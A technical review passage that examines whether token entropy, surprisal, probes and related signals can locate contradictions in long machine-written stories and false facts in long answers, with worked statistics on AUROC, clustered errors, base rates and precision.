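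An unmatched gap may still help in building a warning, because a detector that flags names will catch more errors than one that flags words at random. But a program can find names without any probabilities, so the relevant test is how much the signal adds to what the text already shows. Itkin trained a detector on features of the text alone, such as capital letters, position and overlap with the source document, which reached an AUROC of 0.832. This rose to 0.845 with the addition of surprisal, entropy and the output of a model that checks whether the source supports each sentence. The probabilities came from a small proxy model, so probabilities from the model that wrote the text might have added more.

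### Pairing within a document

Documents differ in average entropy for reasons unrelated to errors, such as genre or the model that wrote them. For example, two stories of equal length might average 1.0 and 1.6 bits. If the first contains one error and the second nine, and the errors are as uncertain as the text around them, the ten errors average 1.54 bits, while the two stories together average 1.3 bits. Comparing each error with the average for its own story removes this gap.

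Itkin found this kind of effect when comparing hallucinated and correct answers to the same questions. Entropy was 0.295 higher in the hallucinated answers when different models wrote the two answers, but only 0.090 higher when the same model wrote both. Much of the larger gap apparently came from differences in style between the models.

Pairing can also make the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for errors and controls in the same stories:

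standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · correlation · SE₁ · SE₂)

If the average for errors and the average for controls each have a standard error of 0.05 bits, and the two are correlated at 0.5 across stories, pairing them by story lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.071 to 0.05 bits. For a gap of 0.14 bits, this narrows the 95% confidence interval from 0.00–0.28 to 0.04–0.24 bits.

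Paired comparisons leave out documents without errors. *Look Before You Leap*, for example, kept only answers that contained both wrong and correct tokens. Such comparisons can show whether a signal locates the error within a flawed story, but not how many false alarms it would raise in a story without errors.

### Counting documents instead of tokens

A study of 100 stories may have a million tokens, but they are not independent observations, because errors come in runs. In RAGTruth, a token has a 90.2% chance of being hallucinated if the previous token was, and a 0.6% chance if it was not. Itkin acknowledges that computing AUROC over tokens exaggerates the effective sample size. The detector's AUROC was 0.840 over tokens but 0.795 over whole examples.

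A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each document before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) · √[Σ over documents (sum of the document's deviations from the mean)²]

If the deviations within a document are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If they all have the same sign, each document counts as roughly one observation. Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

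Treating passages as independent or grouping them by story can change the conclusion. Suppose there are 1,000 error passages, 20 from each of 50 stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits and an average 0.05 bits above a known baseline. The ordinary formula, which assumes independence, gives a 95% interval of 0.025 to 0.075 bits. If passages from the same story have a correlation of 0.3, the clustered interval is −0.014 to 0.114 bits, so the gap could be zero. If several stories come from the same prompt, grouping by prompt is safer.

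Few studies of long text use many documents. *Position* (2025) argues against using the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and 50 stories provide only 50 independent data points, however long the stories are. For AUROC, which is not a simple average, a researcher can draw whole documents at random with replacement, recompute the AUROC, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. This accounts for the clustering, but it can't make up for a small number of documents. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes the paired and clustered calculations easy, and notes that most evaluations of language models still come without error bars.

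### From a mean difference to an AUROC

A narrow interval shows that the averages differ, but a warning has to judge one passage at a time. How well it can do so depends on how widely passages vary around those averages. If the signal has a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in both groups, then:

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 · standard deviation))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two randomly chosen passages, and both vary. Li and colleagues report only averages for their entropy comparison, so the table shows what a gap of 0.14 bits would mean for several possible standard deviations.

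| Standard deviation in both groups (bits) | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 55% |

The same gap could therefore come from a nearly useless detector or a fairly good one, and statistical significance does not show which. With 10,000 independent passages in each group and a standard deviation of 0.4 bits, a gap of 0.14 bits would be about 25 standard errors from zero, but the AUROC would still be 0.60.

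The standard deviation must also be that of the units the detector scores, whether single tokens or averages over several tokens. If single tokens have a standard deviation of 1.2 bits, a 0.14-bit gap gives an AUROC of 0.53 for individual tokens. Averages over 20 independent tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.27 bits, and the same gap would give an AUROC of 0.64. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so averaging helps less than this in practice.

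Entropy can't go below zero and is usually skewed, so a researcher who has the individual scores should compute AUROC from them directly. The normal formula is mainly useful for judging a paper that reports only averages, though it can give a close estimate. For the entropy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Obeso and colleagues measured a recall of 30% at a 10% false-positive rate. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.70 from that recall, and they measured 0.71.

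### From recall to precision

Precision also depends on the base rate, as the earlier example of biographies and stories showed. The general formula is:

precision = recall · base rate / [recall · base rate + false-positive rate · (1 − base rate)]

The table gives results for 1,000 items at a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The error rates of 53% and 5.6% are the shares of hallucinated tokens in two datasets that Itkin used, and the 15% rate is the share of wrong entities in the biographies.

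| Items that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 159 | 47 | 77% |
| 15% | 45 | 85 | 35% |
| 5.6% | 17 | 94 | 15% |
| 1% | 3 | 99 | 3% |

The detector separates errors from correct items equally well in every row. Recall is three times the false-positive rate, so a flag triples the odds that an item is wrong. At a base rate of 1%, this raises the odds from 1:99 to only 3:99. For half of the flags to be right at that base rate, recall would have to be 99 times the false-positive rate. A detector with 30% recall could then flag only 0.3% of correct items.

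### What a study should report

Before anyone calls a signal predictive, the study behind it should report:

- who or what marked the errors, how many the labeller missed and how many correct items it marked wrong, based on a sample that people checked
- how the labels became tokens, how long the spans are, and what share of the text they cover
- the gap from matched passages in the same documents, with the standard deviation in each group
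- the number of documents, and an interval that treats each document as one unit
- AUROC and recall at a stated false-positive rate, on documents that played no part in choosing the threshold, beside the result for a detector that uses only word type and position
- the base rate in the kind of text where the warning will run, and the precision that follows from it
- which tokens the score uses, and whether they include the error itself

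## Contradictions in long stories

The main evidence that a model is less certain at the points where its story goes wrong comes from Li and colleagues. In March 2026 they released ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for long stories, and a checker that looks for contradictions in the resulting stories. They then measured entropy, token probability and perplexity in stories by two models.

### ConStory-Bench and its checker

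Li and colleagues took stories and writing requests from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite them as prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. About 38% of the prompts give only a minimal plot. In the others, the model has to continue an opening, expand an outline, or connect a given beginning and ending.

The benchmark sorts errors into five categories: timeline and plot, characterization, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. In one story, Dorian has blue eyes in the sixth paragraph, but in the seventeenth he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". The benchmark classes this as an appearance mismatch, one of 19 subtypes.

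The checker is also o4-mini, with separate instructions for each category. It had a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.550 on 200 stories in which a Qwen model had planted 1,000 errors. Recall was 0.625 for factual details but only 0.350 for narrative style.

The checker's precision may be lower on ordinary stories, which have far fewer than five errors each. In the planted-error test, it raised 72 false flags, or 0.36 per story. It reported about 0.6 errors per story for the larger of the two models in the entropy comparison. If false flags were equally common there, they would make up more than half of the reported errors. That share could be too high, because the test stories may have been longer and some of the 72 flags may have marked real contradictions that nobody had planted.

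Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the benchmark to stories of up to 100,000 words. They found that the released code counts the subtypes with at least one error in a story, so three appearance mismatches count once. A single error can also count more than once, since their own judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned a single planted contradiction to about four subtypes on average.

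### The three signals in passages with errors

Li and colleagues chose Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B for the comparison because their weights are public, they make enough errors to study, and their entropies are practical to compute. The checker reported 2.13 errors per 10,000 words for the 30B model and 1.69 for the 4B model, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5, the most consistent model in the benchmark. Both Qwen models wrote much less than they were asked to, with stories averaging 2,968 words for the 30B model and 4,919 for the 4B model. Only five of the 30B model's 2,000 stories reached 8,000 words.

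| Signal | Model | Whole text | Error content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 30B | 1.1438 | 1.2814 | +12.03% |
| Entropy (bits) | 4B | 1.0734 | 1.2799 | +19.24% |
| Token probability | 30B | 0.6895 | 0.6522 | −5.41% |
| Token probability | 4B | 0.7097 | 0.6530 | −7.99% |
| Perplexity | 30B | 1.8875 | 1.9354 | +2.54% |
| Perplexity | 4B | 1.8566 | 1.9596 | +5.55% |

All six differences indicate greater uncertainty in the error content. Li and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and makes more wrong choices when it is less certain. They recommend that a system check its text whenever local entropy exceeds a threshold.

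This reading is more plausible than it looks from the small percentages, because the checker quotes whole sentences and most words in a contradictory sentence are harmless. If only one token in a 20-token sentence creates the contradiction, an average gap of 0.14 bits could mean 2.8 extra bits at that token. Its entropy would then be about 3.9 bits, equivalent to a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

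The two models also have almost the same values in their error content, about 1.28 bits of entropy and a probability of 0.65, although their whole-text averages differ. We would expect this if contradictions became likely at a certain level of uncertainty, whichever model was writing. Random false flags would weaken the pattern, so the true gap could be larger. A plausible mechanism is that a model that fails to use the earlier mention of Dorian's eye colour spreads its probability over several colours.

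But two models from one family are a small sample, and the match at 1.28 bits could be a coincidence. Li and colleagues call the entropy difference significant without reporting a statistical test. They also don't report a standard deviation or AUROC, compare the results with similar passages that are correct, or test the threshold they recommend.

Even a well-established difference in average entropy would not show that the model is uncertain whenever it makes an error. If the entropies of error passages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits, 37% of the 30B model's error passages would have lower entropy than its average text.

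### Which passage counts as the error?

A contradiction involves two passages, and Li and colleagues do not say which one they scored. This matters in fiction because the earlier passage is often where the model invented the detail. When it first described Dorian's eyes, any colour would have been acceptable, so high entropy was normal. If "error content" includes both passages, invented details could account for much of the gap.

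The checker's labels don't reliably distinguish the original fact from the passage that contradicts it. The checker records a "fact quote" and a contradicting passage, but its instructions define the fact quote as the contradictory sentence. The fact is supposed to come first, but the published positions show that it doesn't always do so. For geographical contradictions, the average fact is 20.4% of the way through the story and the average contradiction 39.2%, a difference of 18.8 percentage points. The average distance between the two passages is 31.0% of the story's length, which can exceed that difference only if some contradictions come before their facts.

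A better comparison would use later sentences that repeat the detail correctly. Suppose another sentence in the twelfth paragraph had mentioned Dorian's blue eyes. The model would not have been free to invent the colour there, because the story had already established it. Higher entropy at "emerald" than at the second "blue" would support Li and colleagues' reading much more directly than a gap between "emerald" and the whole text.

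Differences between stories could also contribute to the gap. The 30B model had an error density of 2.58 when the prompt gave only a minimal plot and 1.67 when it gave a beginning and an ending. If the minimal-plot stories have higher entropy throughout, they would account for a disproportionate share of both the errors and the high entropy values.

Deliberate surprises are another possible source of bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker does not distinguish errors from twists or withheld information. A twist may well have high entropy, so counting it as an error would widen the gap. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark for stories set in simulated worlds, is stricter. It counts an inconsistency only if the text conflicts with a fact that earlier text states or unavoidably implies, and it does not count changes that the story narrates, such as a character dyeing her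 hair.

### Entropy and surprisal do not match

The published perplexities can be used to check whether the model sampled from the same distribution that Li and colleagues scored. If it did, mean surprisal and entropy should be nearly equal over a large amount of text. For the 30B model, a perplexity of 1.8875 corresponds to a mean surprisal of 0.92 bits, well below the entropy of 1.14 bits.

| Text | Entropy (bits) | Surprisal from perplexity (bits) | Gap (bits) |
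|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, whole text | 1.14 | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| 30B, error content | 1.28 | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| 4B, whole text | 1.07 | 0.89 | −0.18 |
| 4B, error content | 1.28 | 0.97 | −0.31 |

The paper gives two formulas for perplexity, and the gap remains under both. If Li and colleagues averaged 1/p, the mean surprisal can be no higher than the table shows, so the gap is at least as wide.

The most likely explanation is that the entropies describe the model's raw distribution, while the stories were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with truncation. However, Li and colleagues write that their entropy measurements are based on those sampling settings, which suggests that they used the reshaped distribution, though the paper doesn't settle the question. Error content and whole text were presumably measured with the same program, so the reported direction of the difference between them is probably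 right. But a developer can't use 1.28 bits as a threshold without knowing which distribution it refers to.

In the passages with errors, the models seem to have had more plausible next words but still mostly wrote words to which they assigned high probability. In the table, entropy in the 30B model's error content is 0.14 bits higher than in the whole text, but surprisal is only about 0.04 bits higher. For the 4B model, the increases are 0.21 and 0.08 bits. If most contradictions were unlucky draws of improbable words, surprisal should have risen at least as much as entropy. Low-temperature sampling could produce some of this pattern, because it tends to hold surprisal down where several tokens are plausible.

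### How many flags would be real contradictions

In the earlier example of a 650-sentence story with about two contradictions, a threshold that flags 10% of the other sentences would raise about 65 false alarms. Recall depends on the standard deviation, which is unpublished. By the earlier calculation for a 0.14-bit gap, recall would be 18% if the standard deviation were 0.4 bits, 28% if it were 0.2 and 55% if it were 0.1. The table shows the share of flags that would mark real contradictions.

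| Contradictions per 10,000 words | Recall 18% | Recall 28% | Recall 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13 (reported) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 3.4 (adjusted for the checker's mistakes) | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 21 (ten times the reported figure) | 5.7% | 8.7% | 16% |

In the middle column of the first row, an editor would read about 110 flagged sentences to find one contradiction. The second row uses a density corrected for the checker's precision and recall on planted errors.

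The third row is included because the measured density depends heavily on the judge. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang et al., 2026), a study of a story-writing system, used o4-mini as the judge and found 0.66 errors per 10,000 words in stories of about 12,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wan and Chen found 6.2 per 10,000 words in the same model's stories of about 9,400 words, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The two teams used different selections of prompts. Wan and Chen's judge also raises false alarms. When they inserted pairs of consistent statements as controls, it reported a contradiction of the type they were testing in 25% of cases. Still, the roughly tenfold difference means that the true base rate could be much higher than 2.13, though most flags would be wrong even then.

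### Why fiction is difficult for these signals

A story needs moments when many continuations are possible. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) measures this openness by having GPT-4o-mini continue a narrative from each point and computing the entropy over possible next events. High entropy there means the story is hard to predict, which readers may enjoy. Token entropy also rises when a new character needs a name or a scene could open in several ways, so a detector based on it would flag many places that contain no error.

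Contradictions can be easy to predict from the nearby text. If the preceding sentence had described the twin's emerald eyes, "emerald" would be a likely word for Dorian's eyes too. The mistake might even come one word earlier, at "matching", which means both brothers must have the same eye colour. A high-entropy token could then be near the error without being the word a reader would mark.

The fact that rules out "emerald" may be far from the word in the story. Li and colleagues report the average distance between fact and contradiction for seven subtypes across their benchmark, and for six of them it is between 23% and 31% of the story's length.

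| Error subtype | Average distance, share of story | Distance in a 10,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical contradiction | 31.0% | 3,100 words |
| Absolute time contradiction | 29.7% | 2,970 words |
| Memory contradiction | 25.4% | 2,540 words |
| Quantitative mismatch | 23.8% | 2,380 words |
| Core rules violation | 23.4% | 2,340 words |
| Confused names | 23.3% | 2,330 words |
| Confused perspective | 4.7% | 470 words |

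Distance could affect entropy in either direction. A model that fails to use the earlier fact may spread its probability over several answers, or the nearby text may lead it to give a wrong answer high probability. Li and colleagues don't break entropy down by distance or error type, so we can't tell from their averages which happens more often. The two Qwen models also wrote short stories. If the same percentages apply to the 30B model's average story, the facts and contradictions in those six subtypes were only about 700 to 900 words apart. Entropy might behave differently over several thousand words.

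Some errors are omissions, with no wrong token to detect. A story can introduce a mystery and never return to it, or leave a character helpless when an ability established earlier would have solved the problem. Entropy at a particular word can't show that an event is missing from the rest of the book. In stories GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with Wan and Chen's system managing the writing, they found that abandoned plot elements made up 15% of the reported contradictions at 10,000 words and 26% at 100,000. The 26% figure is somewhat inflated because they counted these errors over the whole story but other errors only near the end.

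### Keeping an explicit record of the story

A writing system can store the facts that later text must respect, so that it doesn't have to rely on the model's uncertainty. *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier et al., 2026) describes such a memory for fiction writers, designed for questions such as who knows a secret and when they learned it. If the memory records the color of Dorian's eyes, a checker can compare "emerald" with "blue" no matter how confidently the model wrote the wrong color.

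Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, keeps three kinds of record: each character's current condition, past events that may matter later, and promises that the plot still has to fulfil. Before writing each chapter, the model receives these records and an outline, and it can search or reread earlier chapters. It updates the records afterwards. An unresolved mystery stays in the records until the model marks it resolved, which addresses the omissions that entropy can't detect.

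They compared NSTAgent with a system that rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two systems were about equally consistent at 10,000 words. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent had 7.2 reported contradictions per 10,000 words and the summary system had 9.4. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures at 100,000 words were 7.2 and 11.8. These densities count every reported contradiction, so they are not comparable with Li and colleagues' 2.13.

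The summaries introduced an error that would be hard to detect from entropy. In one 100,000-word story, a character called Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. A later summary changed this to "approximately 1963", and a chapter near the end gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. The model could have written that year with high confidence because the summary it was working from already contained the mistake.

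Records can preserve mistakes too. In another story, NSTAgent named a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The model saved "Haldane" in its records, and every later mention used the wrong name. After that, the name was probably easy to predict, so an entropy-based warning would have been most likely to catch the error when the model first wrote it. Wan and Chen suggest checking each new record against the earlier chapters, which their system does not yet do.

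### Whether uncertainty adds anything to a record

In *Octopus*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) combined entropy control with persistent memory in a system for science fiction, and reported 62% fewer contradictions than with baseline systems. This result doesn't separate the effect of entropy control from that of memory, or test whether entropy can locate an error.

*ConWriter* comes closer to a test of uncertainty as a warning signal. The system writes one scene at a time and checks it against a list of conditions, such as what must already be true and what must not change. It also gives each sentence an uncertainty score, then combines the average, the maximum and any sudden jumps into a score for the scene. When that score is high, the system allows more checking and repair, but it does not treat the score alone as an error.

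When Li, Yang and colleagues removed the uncertainty score and generated 20 stories with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the error density rose from 0.13 to 0.55 per 10,000 words. Removing the checks on conditions raised it to 0.68, and removing the memory of events and characters to 0.75. On its face, this suggests that the uncertainty score helps even when a system already keeps a record of events and characters.

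That comparison is based on few errors, however. Given the lengths of the stories, the full system's density corresponds to a single reported error in all 20. Without the uncertainty score there were roughly eight or nine, but those stories were also twice as long on average, at 7,616 words compared with 3,643. It is also unclear whether token probabilities made the difference. When they are unavailable, *ConWriter* calculates its uncertainty score from word variety and punctuation density, and Li, Yang and colleagues do not say which version they used in this experiment. They report neither an AUROC for the score nor a test of its threshold, so the experiment does not show how well entropy can locate a contradiction.

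## Factual errors in long answers

Factual errors are easier to mark than contradictions in a long story, so tests on them have been larger and report AUROCs rather than only averages. Entropy and surprisal help modestly in finding false statements in long answers, and how much they help depends heavily on what counts as one item.

### Names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues had five open models write long factual answers. The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for information, and from an extension about ten times as large, which adds biographies, court cases and requests for references. Each prompt asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent something. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.1, so nearly every token was the one the model rated most probable, and few of the errors came from randomly sampling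 a less probable token.

A person independently checked 50 of Claude 4 Sonnet's labels and agreed with 84% of them. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the AUROC of Obeso and colleagues' detectors changed by only about 0.01. The two models' labels therefore largely agree, though both sets may contain some of the same mistakes.

An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Perplexity here is computed on single tokens, so it ranks the entities exactly as surprisal would.

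The tables show results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, in that order. HealthBench contains medical questions, TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers, and MATH contains mathematics problems. For MATH, the score for a solution is the highest score of any token in it. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A LoRA probe also involves training a small set of extra weights inside the model.

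| AUROC | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

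| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 29% / 30% | 25% / 24% | 86% / 55% | 45% / 32% |
| Perplexity | 36% / 30% | 20% / 24% | 75% / 50% | 16% / 43% |
| Semantic entropy | 27% / 39% | 24% / 26% | 75% / 55% | 58% / 40% |
| Linear probe | 59% / 65% | 58% / 65% | 76% / 86% | 57% / 69% |
| LoRA probe | 68% / 72% | 68% / 71% | 91% / 95% | 69% / 65% |

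At that false-positive rate, entropy misses about 70% of the false entities in LongFact answers and 75% in medical ones. At the 15% base rate used earlier, 56% of the LoRA probe's flags on the 70B model's LongFact answers would be correct, compared with 35% of entropy's.

Wrong labels can't explain entropy's low score, because the LoRA probe reached 0.90 on the same labels. The earlier formula for mislabelled data puts entropy's true AUROC for the 70B model at no more than 0.76, a value it would reach only if the probe were perfect. This limit assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to both signals. The probe may break that assumption, since it was trained on labels produced in the same way and could have learned to reproduce the labelling model's mistakes.

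### What the probes add

Probes have an advantage over entropy because they learn from thousands of labelled answers. Still, they did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, although their training data included none of the medical answers, while entropy did worse. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so a builder can't avoid labelling long text.

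Obeso and colleagues also used the LoRA probe's scores to interrupt answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A program checked the score at every token and, if it rose above a threshold, stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 19% of the questions, down from 76%, and got 50% of its attempts right, up from 28%.

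For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss of right answers too great for practical use. Entropy would probably have given a worse trade-off, since its AUROC on this model's short answers was lower. A better detector also can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and Qwen 2.5 7B was right on only 11% of the questions it still attempted.

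### Are short answers really that much easier?

The difference between 0.94 on trivia and 0.74 on LongFact is partly due to how Obeso and colleagues chose the trivia questions. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only those that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removed questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, for which right and wrong answers would have similar entropy.

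Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions without that filter. Entropy at the first meaningful token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.79. This signal differs slightly from the maximum over the answer, but agreement in meaning among sampled answers also had a lower AUROC, 0.78, compared with 0.91 for semantic entropy, a closely related measure, on the filtered questions.

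For this model, the real difference between trivia and LongFact may therefore be closer to 0.05 than 0.20. Short questions can still be considerably easier, since the same first-token signal reached 0.89 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

### HalluEntity

Yeh and colleagues found a much weaker signal in their dataset, HalluEntity. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 entities, of which 15% are wrong. The entities cover all the text, including words like "is" and "born" as well as names and dates. The researchers took token probabilities from 17 open models, none of which had written the biographies, and scored each entity by averaging over its tokens.

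The table gives the results with Llama 3 8B as the scoring model. Precision and recall are calculated at the threshold with the highest F1, a measure that balances the two.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

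Surprisal and entropy improved very little on flagging every entity, which would give a precision of 15% and a recall of 100%. The choice of scoring model made little difference. Across all 17 models, the AUROC of entropy ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, and phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest.

Word type was more informative. In the biographies, 36% of numbers were wrong, as were 34% of common nouns, 31% of proper nouns and 29% of adjectives, but only 12% of prepositions. Only 13% of people's names were wrong, probably because the prompt had supplied the subject's name. Errors were four times as common at the end of a sentence as at the start.

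These rates could almost serve as a detector on their own. Nouns, names, adjectives and numbers make up 47% of the words. By a rough calculation, flagging all of them would catch about 70% of the wrong words and wrongly flag about 40% of the correct ones, for an AUROC of about 0.65. This is higher than entropy's 0.57 and requires no probabilities, though the comparison is loose because the 0.65 is for words and the 0.57 is for entities.

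Focus scores only keywords, such as names and nouns, and gives every other token a score of zero. For each keyword, it adjusts the probabilities for how rare each token is in ordinary text, then adds surprisal and entropy together. It then adds part of the scores of earlier tokens, weighted by the model's attention to them. For example, if a footballer's biography wrongly mentions a "Ukrainian club", a high score on that phrase also raises the score of the club's name later in the text.

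Carrying suspicion forward from earlier tokens helped detect errors late in a sentence, where models are often overconfident, but it also raised more false alarms there. Focus also flagged many correct names, such as the film title "A Bronx Tale". SAR weights surprisal by how much the sentence's meaning changes when a token is removed. Removing "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence about Santa Cruz barely changes the measured meaning, so SAR gives the name little weight even when it is wrong. In biographies with fewer than 10% wrong entities, every method had an F1 of only about 0.2.

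### How much of the gap is due to proxy scoring?

The low AUROCs in HalluEntity may be explained by the fact that the scoring models had not written the text. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) measured open models' entropy on text that the models had generated themselves. They divided answers into short claims and scored each claim by its highest token entropy. For biographies of subjects from a collection that HalluEntity also uses, the average AUROC across five models was 0.64. That is only 0.07 above the HalluEntity result, and the difference in pooling could account for some of the gap.

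In their LongFact results for Llama 3.3 70B, the highest token entropy in a claim had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.71 in the test by Obeso and colleagues. Both teams tested the same model on prompts from the same collection, and both calculated the maximum token entropy from that model's own probabilities. The 0.19 difference is larger than the gap that proxy scoring was supposed to explain.

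The two studies differed mainly in the items they scored and how those items were labeled. Fan and colleagues scored whole claims, in which the most uncertain token may belong to a verb or a connecting phrase, while Obeso and colleagues scored only the name, date or other detail. Fan and colleagues also used 50 hand-picked topics and checked claims against Wikipedia articles instead of the wider web.

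HalluEntity has similar complications. It counts ordinary words as correct items, and some of them have high entropy for grammatical reasons. Its averages also favour long names with predictable endings. Its scoring models appear to be base versions, which lack the post-training that teaches a model to answer questions, whereas Obeso and colleagues used post-trained models.

Errors in one model's text can be detected with another model, at least from the second model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues applied each LoRA probe to text by other models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's result on its own model's text. Proxy scoring probably explains some of the gap for entropy, but the choice of items and pooling could explain as much. None of the three teams scored the same entities with both the writing model's entropy and a proxy's, which would be needed to separate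 these effects.

### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about facts

Most false alarms come from places where a model has several good ways to continue. Suppose that after "Marie Curie was born in", a model gives these probabilities to four candidates, each a single token:

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "born in Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.3 | the same claim |
| Warszawa | 0.1 | the same claim in another spelling |
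| Paris | 0.1 | contradicts it |
| 1867 | 0.5 | a different claim, also true |

The entropy is 1.69 bits, and "Warsaw" has a surprisal of 1.74 bits. Most of the entropy comes from the choice between the place and the year, rather than from uncertainty about where Curie was born. Of the places, the model assigns 80% of the probability to Warsaw, the correct one.

In a long answer, this freedom of topic is likely to matter more than spelling or synonyms. The question "Where was Marie Curie born?" rules out a year as the answer, but a biography can cover her birth, studies or prizes in almost any order. A model can also list an actor's films in any order, so a correct title can have a low probability at the point where it appears.

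The pattern HalluEntity found within sentences fits this explanation. Surprisal produced the most false alarms near the start of sentences, where errors were rarest. In the footballer's biography, it was high at "Fernandinho began", where many continuations were possible, and lower at the later details.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to ignore alternatives that don't affect the truth of what the model wrote. Yeh and colleagues computed it as follows. At each position, a program takes the ten likeliest tokens and puts each in place of the one that the model wrote. A separate language-inference model, trained to judge how two statements relate, then decides whether the new version implies the original, contradicts it or does neither. The program discards the tokens that do neither and computes:

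CCP score = −log [P(same claim) / (P(same claim) + P(contradicting claims))]

For "Warsaw", the probability of the same claim is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and that of a contradicting claim is 0.1. The score ignores the year, so it is −log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.32 bits, far below the surprisal of 1.74 bits. If the model had written "Paris", the score would be −log₂(0.1/0.5) = 2.32 bits, so the wrong answer would still score high. If it had written "1867", no candidate would contradict it, and the score would be 0.

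CCP makes the correction that long answers seem to need, but it improved results very little in these tests. In HalluEntity, it had the same AUROC as surprisal and entropy. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, it averaged 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on LongFact, compared with 0.64 and 0.54 for the highest token entropy.

In HalluEntity, CCP improved on surprisal in one measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring items. CCP scored 0.25 and surprisal scored 0.17, so CCP's strongest warnings were right more often, even though it ranked the remaining entities poorly.

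Comparing single tokens is a likely difficulty for the method. An alternative may be only the first piece of a name, or a word such as "the" that could lead to a true or a false statement, and the inference model has to judge it before the sentence is complete. CCP also can't correct the underlying probabilities, so if the model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong city, the score is close to zero.

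### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy compares complete phrases instead of single tokens. To score an entity in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before the entity and had the model write ten new continuations, each up to twice as long as the original entity. GPT-4.1 compared every pair, and the researchers grouped continuations that it judged to imply each other. They used each group's share of the ten continuations as its probability and computed the entropy over the groups.

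Suppose the ten continuations of "Marie Curie was born in" are "Warsaw" four times, "Warszawa" once, "the city of Warsaw" once, "1867" three times and "Paris" once. The entropy over the five phrases is 2.05 bits. Grouping the phrases by meaning combines the three versions of Warsaw into one group with a share of 0.6, which lowers the entropy to 1.30 bits.

The remaining entropy is misleading because the year forms its own group. Grouping removes differences in wording but not in topic, whereas CCP discards the year. If the model were asked where Curie was born, its answers would not include years, and nine answers of "Warsaw" and one of "Paris" would have a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits.

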